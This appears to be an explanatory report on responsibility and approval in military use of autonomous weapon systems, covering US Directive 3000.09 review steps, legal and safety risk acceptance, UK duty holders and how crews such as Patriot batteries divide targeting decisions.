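# Responsibility and Reporting Channels in the Military Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems

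## What is an autonomous weapon system, and which decisions about it do people still make?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack a target without further action by an operator once a person has switched it on. People still decide to launch it and set where it may search, for how long, and for what kind of object. But at the moment of attack, no person chooses the particular truck or radar it hits. Armed forces therefore have to decide in advance what each person must do when such a weapon is used, and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

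These weapons predate the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI). Israel's Harpy, a drone that hunts radars, dates from the early 1990s. The United States issued its first policy on them, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the reissued version. International talks have not produced an agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Much of the public debate uses the directive's glossary, which classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets, so a very sophisticated weapon can fall in the least autonomous category.

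Any organization that uses such a weapon already has rules about force. The chain of command is the line of designated people through whom orders and control pass. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June and covering AI in national security, ties the term to the pursuit of a "lawful objective". Engagement authority is the power, held by a named post or person, to order or permit an attack on a target. Rules of engagement are orders from competent authority on when, where and against whom force may be used, and they can be stricter than the law. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in armed conflict. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain, and take feasible precautions.

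### Three categories of weapon

The Harpy is a fairly clear case of an autonomous weapon system. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how it works in *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026). A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, compares the signals it detects with a stored library of hostile air defence systems, and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack. Claims that newer weapons are autonomous are less certain. Ukrainian intelligence has called Russia's V2U drone autonomous, but Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, that nobody has yet fielded a drone with full onboard autonomy and that Russia has come closest.

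An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system lets its operator stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. It is still autonomous because it doesn't need the operator's consent to fire. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of Altius drones, which the American company Anduril has marketed as able to run a whole mission while a person watches. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, which would make the drones, as used, semi-autonomous.

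A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American attack drone, were semi-autonomous: a person flew the drone and chose the target, and the guidance system could keep pursuing that target if the radio link failed. "Fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves on a target a person picked, are also semi-autonomous. Software in such systems may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, and even time the shot, provided that the operator keeps control of the selection. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) presents the Bullfrog, a counter-drone gun that the US Marine Corps chose in July 2026, as fielded autonomous hardware, but the features it describes, automatically tracking drones and aiming at them, would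 not by themselves take a weapon out of the semi-autonomous category.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons then depends largely on what counts as a "specific target group". The Department of Defense gives the examples of a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, and expressly excludes a type of target, such as one model of tank. An operator who picks a formation has chosen particular vehicles in a particular place, whereas one who picks a model has only described what a target looks like, and the weapon selects the objects that match. If a type were enough, the Harpy would count as semi-autonomous, because its library is a list of radar types, and hardly any weapons would count as autonomous.

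Sari draws the same distinction on legal grounds. The duty to verify a target applies to the specific object being attacked. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether the vehicle in view is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

An autonomous weapon generally needs senior review, in which three top defence officials must approve it before development and again before fielding. Some supervised defensive systems are exempt. Weapons with no autonomous mode do not need this review.

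In Tan's example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The glossary does not settle whether the swarm may then look for them one by one. If the drones had followed the same tanks throughout, the operator's choice of target would arguably still hold. But if they search the area for anything resembling a tank, they are selecting targets by type, and the weapon has changed category in mid-flight without anyone deciding that it should.

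### The decisions people still make

US policy requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey similarly said that references to human judgment and control in the draft UN text should not imply constant direct control. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a NOTUS article, nonetheless quotes a US defence official as saying that under the US directive an operator "has always been in the loop". That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive, which sets out how to approve weapons that choose their own targets.

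In order, the human decisions are these:

1. **Approving the design.** Officials decide whether the weapon may enter formal development. Designers also make choices that carry through to every later strike, such as which radar signatures go into the library and how close a match must be.
2. **Fielding it.** Officials decide again before units receive the weapon for operations, as opposed to tests and exercises.
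3. **Choosing the mission.** A commander decides that this weapon suits this task, and must keep to the uses that its testing, training and approval cover.
4. **Setting target class, area and duration.** The commander and operator fix what the weapon may attack, where, and for how long. If it cannot finish within those limits, it must stop or ask for further input.
5. **Activating it.** An operator switches the weapon on or launches it, under someone's engagement authority. From here an autonomous weapon can select targets.
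6. **Supervising.** Someone watches and stays ready to intervene. If the weapon is out of contact, nobody can do this.
7. **Ending the attack.** An operator deactivates the weapon or a commander calls it off, unless it stops by itself.
8. **Assessing the result.** People establish what the weapon hit and whether they had meant it to.
9. **Reporting.** They pass on malfunctions, unexpected behaviour and suspected breaches of the law.

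Which member of a unit takes the later steps depends on the weapon and the crew. The machine takes over tasks between activation and the end of the attack. In Sari's account of verification, an attacker has to gather information about a target, judge how reliable it is, decide whether that kind of object is a lawful target, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one they judged lawful. With the Harpy, people decide before launch what kind of object is a lawful target, and the weapon does the rest.

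The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, does not accept that machines may make such legal determinations. According to Sari, it holds that users must satisfy themselves at activation that every strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful. Sari replies that there is no particular target to verify at that point. The disagreement affects step 4, because the ICRC's view requires limits tight enough for a person to vouch for every possible strike beforehand, while Sari's requires the person to have good grounds to trust the machine's checking.

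### Three senses of responsibility

Writers on autonomous weapons use "responsible" in at least three senses. The first is having a task, such as an operator's job of watching a screen. The second is answering to a superior for that task, as the operator's commander does if nobody was watching the screen. The third is being liable or blameworthy for the outcome. A court or an inquiry decides this afterwards, and may find against the operator, the commander, both or neither.

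An article in The Cove, an Australian Army discussion forum, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to authorize a strike that an ally's AI model has recommended. The commander neither built nor reviewed the model and cannot fully audit it, and the legal adviser has thirty seconds to speak. The commander still answers for the strike, even though other people and a machine performed nearly all the tasks behind the recommendation.

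Official language tends not to distinguish between these senses. The defence official quoted by NOTUS also said that responsibility for lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". This rules out the software but doesn't specify how responsibility is divided between, for example, an operator and a colonel. The draft text in the UN talks has a similar problem. *Box V* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the draft's statement that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. That statement is true in the second and third senses, since software cannot answer to a superior or stand trial, but untrue in the first, because the purpose of the weapon is to hand tasks to a machine. Sari proposes to read another disputed clause of the draft, on human assessment of legal obligations, in the second sense, so that a person must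 be answerable for the assessment but need not perform every part of it.

### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

The memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to be public. The order also started a debate about software that connects weapons to other systems. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which brings together sensor feeds, algorithms, weapon platforms and the people who use them. The 2023 version of the directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", so whether it covers Maven depends on whether Maven counts as a weapon system.

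Bondar and Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon system should cover software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike. They say such software would meet the existing functional test, which is whether something selects and engages targets. They would count "any agent" that can do this without further human intervention, whether it is in a munition or in the software that commands one. They point to Ukraine, where drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions and a battlefield program called Delta connects them. They also read the June memorandum as placing accountability at every level of command. That reading is generous, since the memorandum's sentence about commanders' accountability concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy.

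Some current and former officers also consider Maven a weapon. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, summarizing an investigation by Katrina Manson for *WIRED*, quotes General Christopher Donahue, a four-star Army commander, answering "Oh, absolutely" when asked whether Maven is a weapons system. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy fire control officer, agreed and wanted its users trained as they would be for a weapon. Those users had no formal training programme, although the Army began to build Maven into its training in March 2026. The Pentagon maintains that Maven is not a weapon, and Palantir officials argue that sending coordinates to a fighter jet is not the same as releasing a bomb.

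Maven could be a weapon system without being an autonomous one. If it is a weapon system and people approve each target, it is semi-autonomous. It would not need senior review, but it would need realistic testing, a legal review, an interface that trained users can understand, and certified operators. These requirements cover most of what Probasco is asking for. Only software that sent drones against targets no person had chosen would be autonomous, and Bondar and Mande themselves describe that as a near-future capability.

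There is a reasonable case for keeping the definition as it is. For Sari, the difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support tool is that the weapon selects targets without a human, while the tool informs a person's choice. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that decision-support systems raise problems that the debate on autonomous weapons has missed or barely explored, so rules written for weapons may suit them poorly. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), likewise identifies the urgent problem as the spread of modern AI to more kinds of operation, rather than autonomy itself. A broad definition would also be hard to apply. At one point Bondar and Mande would include any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which could cover software that only sorts intelligence, and three senior officials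 cannot review all of that. Tan would keep the three categories and clarify them, though he concedes that AI agents able to plan and carry out several steps have no obvious place among them.

A weakness of the narrow definition is that the person choosing a target may give the choice very little thought. The Israeli military described Lavender, a system it used in Gaza, as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was autonomous. Journalists at *+972 Magazine* reported that officers approved its recommendations after about twenty seconds, and the military called the magazine's figures baseless. The Cove notes that a clear procedure is needed whichever account is right. The American glossary would treat a twenty-second approval and a two-hour one alike, since a person selected the target in both, and widening the definition to cover software would not change this.

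Congress has been trying another route, attaching duties to the use of AI in attacks whatever the software is called. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon in June how its update would guard against harm from AI targeting recommendations as well as from weapons. By then the Senate Armed Services Committee had finished a draft defence bill covering both. The bill would require human supervision, a means of stopping the system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft's phrase "ultimate human responsibility" also appears in a provision by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy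 and Oyer, 2026) describes that provision as a way to keep human authority over lethal force. The draft does not define adequate human judgment.

The UN talks have reached a position somewhere between the two American ones. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, describes such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target. Under that wording, software could be part of a system only if it is joined to a weapon. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, France wanted the description to stay broad, and several delegations added that including a system does not amount to banning it. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) urged states to preserve the characterization in the group's draft report.

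The US Department of Defense defines an "operator" as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. If Maven is a weapon system, the analyst who clicks to send coordinates is an operator, so the armed services must certify that analyst's training and the directive's duty of care applies to the analyst. If it is not, the directive's duties begin with the crew of whatever weapon receives the coordinates, though the law of war still binds the analyst.

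## Which officials answer for the weapon before a unit may use it?

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which then Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved that January, is still the best guide to who must do what, because no later update is public. The White House memorandum ordered an update but not its publication, so the Pentagon may have issued one without making it public. The Pentagon has also moved some of the offices involved since 2023.

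Under that version no single official answers for the weapon as a whole. Three senior officials approve it, but most of the work falls on the military department that wants it, meaning the Army, the Navy or the Air Force under its civilian secretary. Special Operations Command and the defence agencies have the same duties for their own weapons. The Department of Defense divides the work like this:

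| Task | Who oversees it or sets the standard | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Under Secretary for Policy, who receives the requests | Three senior officials, in the senior review |
| Testing during development | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Military department |
| Testing in realistic combat conditions | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Military department |
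| Testing of AI components | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer | Military department |
| Legal review | General Counsel | Military department |
| Operator training | Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness | Military department, which certifies the operators |
| Doctrine | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, for joint operations | Military department, for its own forces |

The military department must certify that operators know what the system can do, so it is responsible if nobody taught a crew that their weapon sometimes confuses buses with missile launchers. Combatant commanders, who run operations, must then keep the weapon within its approved uses.

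The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plans of the largest programmes and judges whether a weapon works against an enemy who is trying to fool it. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the director's office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would meanwhile make the office legally responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected.

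The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer used to report to the Deputy Secretary but now reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The office that evaluates a weapon's AI therefore answers to one of the three officials who decide whether to develop the weapon. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, says the move has helped it work faster, though some analysts had warned that it could bury AI efforts. The office may also have a new name. Soldier Systems (2026) carried an announcement about a "Super Intelligence Office" that supports Maven and appears to be the same organization.

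Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials will discuss giving it acquisition and other powers like those of a military service. Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment, already has a military department's duties under the directive. If the new command also starts buying weapons, someone will have to decide whether the command or the service supplying its troops must test the weapons and certify their operators.

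### The senior review, step by step

The review first applies when a weapon is about to enter formal development. For a major programme, this is "Milestone B", when the department commits to engineering a product. For others, it comes after the preliminary design review. Michael Horowitz, whom the Pentagon had assigned the 2023 rewrite of the policy, told Breaking Defense that the policy does not cover the earlier science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. He also said that it does not prohibit any particular weapon.

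1. The military department decides whether its weapon is autonomous and whether an exemption applies. It can ask for advice from the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a panel drawn from the policy, research, acquisition, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff.
2. If no exemption applies, the department sends a request to the Under Secretary for Policy.
3. The working group helps three officials to examine the weapon. They are the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer.
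4. These officials verify seven points. All three must approve before formal development can start.
5. The military department develops and tests the weapon, then submits it again before fielding.
6. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the one for Research and Engineering, and the three officials verify another seven points. Without their approval, the weapon cannot go to units for operations.

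A prototype that a unit uses in operations also needs the fielding approval, however the department acquired it. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A substantially modified weapon must go through the review again.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment over force | Demonstrations have shown that they can, and that they can use the weapon lawfully and with appropriate care |
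| Time and area | The weapon will finish within the intended limits, or else stop or ask for input | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for this risk | No separate check |
| Safety and security | The design minimizes failures and their consequences | Protections are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
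| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethics principles and responsible-AI plan | Use of the AI will follow both |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |
| Training and doctrine | No separate check | Both are adequate, and crews and commanders use them |
| Controls | No separate check | Trained operators can understand them, see the weapon's status and switch functions on and off |

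If the US Army wanted to develop something like the Harpy, officials at the first review would ask how closely a signal had to match the radar library and what the drone would do when it reached the edge of its search area. They would also ask about a hostile radar parked beside a hospital. By the second review, they should have results from tests, including tests against decoys, and evidence that crews understood the weapon's limits.

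Before fielding, the directive doesn't require reviewers to make a specific finding on time and area limits or the risk to non-targets. This is odd, because by then testers should know how often the weapon strays or hits the wrong object, whereas officials at the first review have only a design to assess. Reviewers would presumably consider both issues when they assess testing or human judgment.

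The check on AI principles looks weak in practice. It relies partly on a 2022 plan with 64 tasks. By April 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found 29 of them unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The department also had no measure of whether completing the tasks made its AI more trustworthy. Only three of the ten authorized posts in the responsible-AI division were filled.

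GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, although a monitoring regime is a condition for fielding an autonomous weapon. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and it is unclear whether any would need senior review. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. The directive is stricter for weapons, since approval requires consistency with the ethics principles and the 2022 plan.

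The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fix staffing problems and clarify who does what, but had not carried them out by 22 October. Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

### Which weapons are exempt?

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons** with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
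- **Supervised defences for bases and crewed platforms**, such as ships, when they fire at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) to stop attacks that come too fast or in too great a number.
- **Supervised defences for uncrewed vehicles and vessels** on operations, again firing only at materiel.
- **Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel**, for example by jamming a drone's electronics.

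The exemptions for defensive weapons probably exist because a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to a volley of missiles, and a missile has nobody inside it. But materiel also includes crewed aircraft and vehicles, so a supervised defensive weapon that could kill a pilot may still be exempt.

The exemptions depend on intended use, so the same weapon can be exempt for one use and not for another. If a later version of the Bullfrog gun fired by itself at drones attacking a base, with a soldier able to stop it, it would be exempt. If a unit took the gun forward to hunt enemy drones, it would probably need review, because it would no longer be defending anything nearby.

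The military department makes this judgment about its own weapon. It is supposed to document the reason for an exemption before development and again before fielding, but it doesn't need the three reviewers to agree. This is probably where a weapon can most easily escape scrutiny, since a department in a hurry has an obvious interest in calling it semi-autonomous or defensive. Departments do face pressure to move quickly. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

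An exempt weapon skips only the senior review, and the other requirements still apply.

### What does the legal review cover?

The military department must make sure that the weapon gets a legal review, which in practice is done by military or civilian lawyers working for the department. For weapons in the senior review, the department must coordinate the legal review with the Pentagon's General Counsel. Lawyers do a preliminary review before development, when they can still influence the design, and must finish a legal review before fielding.

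In a weapons review, reviewers normally check whether a treaty or other rule bans the weapon, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that users could not direct it at a lawful target. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the United Kingdom to review new weapons. The United States is not a party to that protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy.

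Reviewers examine the weapon in its intended uses and do not approve particular attacks. This works well for a rifle, which behaves the same in a desert and a city. But whether a weapon that chooses targets is lawful may depend on where it is used. A lawyer might accept a radar-hunting drone for use over open sea and reject it for use near a civilian airport, whose radars could resemble those in the drone's target library. So the review is useful to a commander only if its conditions reach the people who plan missions. The commander still has to judge whether a particular attack would be lawful.

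### Who accepts the remaining safety risk?

Some risk of an accident remains after testing, and a named official has to accept it. The directive requires military departments to follow Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's method for system safety, issued in 2012 and amended in 2023. Engineers list the ways a system could cause unintended harm. For each, they estimate how bad the outcome could be and how likely it is, then combine the two estimates into a risk level.

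A death counts as catastrophic. The standard's example probabilities refer to the whole life of one item, such as one gun:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
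| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, the top acquisition official of the military department decides whether to accept a high risk. A programme executive officer, who runs a group of related programmes, decides on serious risks, and the manager of the individual programme decides on medium and low risks. A representative of the future users must also agree to any high or serious risk. The titles are changing as the Pentagon reorganizes its buying. For example, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that in July Hegseth ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned systems.

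Take a supervised gun that protects an air base from drones. The hazard is that it mistakes a friendly helicopter for a drone and kills someone on board. All the figures here are invented:

- The gun misidentifies 1 approaching helicopter in 10,000.
- The operator fails to stop it in 1 of every 20 such cases.
- The burst kills someone in 1 of every 5 cases in which the gun fires.
- Over its life the gun is switched on for 2,000 helicopter approaches.

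The chance of a death on each approach is 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.2, or one in a million. Over 2,000 approaches it is about 1 in 500. That probability is classed as "occasional" and a death as catastrophic, so the risk is high and the department's top acquisition official would have to sign.

Engineers then add a device that blocks firing when it detects a friendly aircraft's transponder. If the device fails 1 time in 100, the probability falls to 1 in 50,000, which is "remote", and a programme executive officer can accept the risk. Next they fit a mechanical stop so that the barrel can't point at the helicopters' usual approach lane. If 1 helicopter in 100 strays from the lane, and these failures are independent, the probability falls to 1 in 5 million. The risk is now medium, and the programme manager can accept it.

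This result depends heavily on the operator. If a tired crew facing a swarm stops only half of the mistaken engagements, instead of 19 out of 20, the final risk is ten times higher, at 1 in 500,000. The risk is then classed as "remote" again, and the decision returns to the programme executive officer. An optimistic guess about how operators will react can therefore allow a lower-ranking official to sign.

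The bands are also wide. A catastrophic risk just under 1 in 1,000 gets the same rating as one of 1 in a million. With 500 guns in service, the first would mean roughly a 39 percent chance of at least one fatal accident, and the second about 0.05 percent.

The misidentification rate may be the hardest figure to defend. Testers would need about 30,000 error-free approaches, in conditions like those the gun will meet, to be 95 percent confident that the rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000. According to the standard, engineers can seldom estimate how likely software is to fail from past data, so they must grade it by how much control it has and how bad a failure could be. The grade determines how much analysis and testing the programme must do.

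All of this concerns accidents. An official who accepts the helicopter risk is not judging whether the civilian harm expected from a planned attack would be excessive, and signing does not determine who would be legally liable for a crash.

### How does the United Kingdom assign the risk?

British practice relies more on a named commander. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. In a 2009 review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave criticized the Ministry of Defence for spreading responsibility for safety among many people and committees. The ministry then introduced duty holders, who answer personally for foreseeable risk to life in the activities they control.

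Military aviation has three levels of duty holder. A delivery duty holder typically commands a station or a similar force, an operating duty holder is a more senior officer, and the senior duty holder is normally the head of the service. Each must be satisfied that a risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the burden of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A duty holder who cannot meet that standard must refer the risk upward or stop the activity.

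In the example of the gun, a US programme manager could accept the 1 in 5 million risk once the matrix rated it medium. A British duty holder would still have to ask whether another cheap safeguard was available, however small the risk already was. The duty holder also controls the flying or firing that creates the danger, whereas the American signatory is an acquisition official who may never visit the base. But a station commander may know much less about the software than the people who bought it, and has to rely on their safety case.

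JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, adds a second named official for AI. It requires the ministry's main organizations to have Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee whether AI projects follow the ministry's ethical principles. Their role could overlap with the duty holder's. If a targeting model performed badly on vehicles that allies use, the AI officer would have reason to question its reliability and the duty holder would have to consider the danger to friendly troops. Neither role replaces the commander's legal duties in an attack. The duty-holder system grew out of accident prevention, so it is better suited to accidents, such as a gun firing at the wrong helicopter, than to civilian deaths that planners expected from a strike.

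### Does the review have a standard that anyone can check?

Critics most often complain that the directive never defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". The United States replied in a 2016 statement to the United Nations, recounted by Noah Tan in Just Security, that the phrase is deliberately flexible because the right level changes with the weapon's operating environment. This is a fair point because a ship under missile attack and a drone searching a town need different arrangements, and requiring a person to approve every shot would make some defences useless. The British phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", is no more exact, and The Cove treats the two countries' wording as separate formulations.

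The directive gives the phrase some content by requiring reviewers to look at training, controls, limits on time and area, and the means of switching functions off. But it sets no minimum, so in practice the three officials decide what counts as "appropriate". Nothing in the text would stop them from approving a weapon that searched a whole province for a week, provided that its commander intended this and the tests went well.

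The reviewers' decisions would therefore be the best evidence of what the standard requires, but the department does not have to publish them. Courts also apply loose standards, such as "reasonable care", but people can read earlier judgments to see how courts applied them. Tan thinks a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons. Tan knows of no reports to the contrary, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly confirmed this. The reviewers have the power to approve such weapons, however, and outsiders cannot tell whether they have approved any.

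*DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* presented the 2023 text as a sign of the Department of Defense's commitment to being a "transparent global leader". That is a reasonable description of the rules, which are unusually detailed for a public document, but not of how officials apply them. The department has good reasons to keep a weapon's target library or its weaknesses against jamming secret, but these don't explain why it could not publish how many weapons it has reviewed and refused, or a general account of what it regards as enough human judgment. Congress sees more than the public does because the defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires yearly reports to the congressional defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

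The Senate committee's draft would supply part of the missing minimum by writing the senior review into law and listing features that a weapon must have, including a manual fail-safe and monitoring data for the people controlling it. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the coming update, because the military will want reliable weapons, but he also saw an opportunity for Congress to protect the human role in decisions about force. Commanders have good reason to reject a weapon that might hit their own troops, but less reason to reject one that works well and leaves its operator very little to decide.

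## Who in a unit is responsible for each step of an attack?

Once a weapon reaches a unit, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 assigns duties according to what people do with it. Anyone who authorizes its use, directs its use or operates it must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The glossary doesn't define "appropriate care." The directive also doesn't mention brigades, batteries or ships' captains, so orders and rules of engagement have to specify which posts hold these duties.

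Among the people who use weapons in operations, the directive names only the combatant commanders. They must keep an autonomous weapon within its approved uses and build it into mission planning. But a combatant commander is a four-star officer who may run operations across the Middle East and will rarely know that a particular crew is about to launch. These duties mostly reach a unit as limits written into its orders.

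The main international rule is Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I, which binds the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia and Ukraine. The United States is not a party, but it also requires its forces to take feasible precautions. The article applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and refrain from an attack if they expect excessive civilian harm.

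Governments have disagreed about how far down the ranks these duties apply. Until 2005, Switzerland held that they bound only commanders of battalions and larger units. On the ordinary reading, they bind whoever plans or decides on an attack. A sergeant who picks a target for a drone therefore has the same duties as a general who approves a bombing plan, though the sergeant can usually do much less to check the target.

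This wording does not clearly cover the operator of an autonomous weapon. A soldier who loads a search area that someone else drew, and launches on someone else's order, may not have planned or decided anything. Under the American directive, that soldier still "operates" the weapon and must take appropriate care. Quéguiner (2006), a legal adviser at the ICRC, writes in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful also applies to the people carrying it out.

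### What does each person need to know?

People who decide on attacks seldom see the target themselves. Quéguiner argues that each link in the chain of decision has its own level of liability. The intelligence service is responsible if it supplies unreliable information. The commander is responsible if the information was reliable but the commander made a wrong decision through incompetence, negligence or bad faith.

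Soldiers don't always divide the blame this way. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. On Quéguiner's account, the people who supplied the reports might share the fault, but Ramos still had to answer for the order.

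With an autonomous weapon, the person who authorizes an attack needs to know what the weapon will attack, what it tends to mistake for a target, how far and how long it will search, and whether anyone can call it back. Quéguiner notes that if time passes between the decision and the attack, the attacker must update the intelligence. This is harder with a loitering weapon because it is designed to wait before it attacks.

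Whoever directs the weapon's use, such as the officer on watch in a headquarters, needs to know the current rules of engagement, the positions of friendly forces and the state of the radio link. The operator must know which actions the machine will take and which it leaves to a person, and the weapon's controls are supposed to make this clear.

The military departments must certify operators. The Department of Defense directive requires commanders to be trained in the weapon's autonomy and its limits but not to be certified, so a commander could authorize an attack without the certificate that the weapon's operator must have. The directive has no specific training requirement for the intelligence officer or the lawyer.

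### How do real crews divide the work?

Air defence crews have worked with automatic firing for decades. In a Patriot battery, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, the crew controls firing from a truck-mounted cabin. A tactical control officer, often a lieutenant, is in charge. A tactical control assistant works at a second console, and a third soldier handles communications. The battery commander is responsible for the crew's training and readiness but may be elsewhere when the crew fires.

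The battalion has a cabin of its own, where a tactical director and an assistant coordinate several batteries. Higher still, an area air defence commander sets the rules for a whole region. One of these is the weapons control status, an order that tells units how freely they may fire:

- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile.
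- **Weapons hold:** they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

In semi-automatic mode, a member of the Patriot crew must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the computer fires at tracks that meet its criteria unless the crew stops it. Higher headquarters usually keep the authority to engage aircraft, but batteries often hold it for ballistic missiles, which can arrive within minutes. A lieutenant in the battery may therefore let the computer fire at a missile without asking permission.

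That arrangement depends on the computer telling jets from missiles, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. It also depends on communications. American air defence doctrine has used "autonomous operation" in an older sense that describes the crew, whatever mode the computer is in. In that sense, a unit is autonomous when it has lost all contact with higher headquarters, and its commander then takes full responsibility for its fire.

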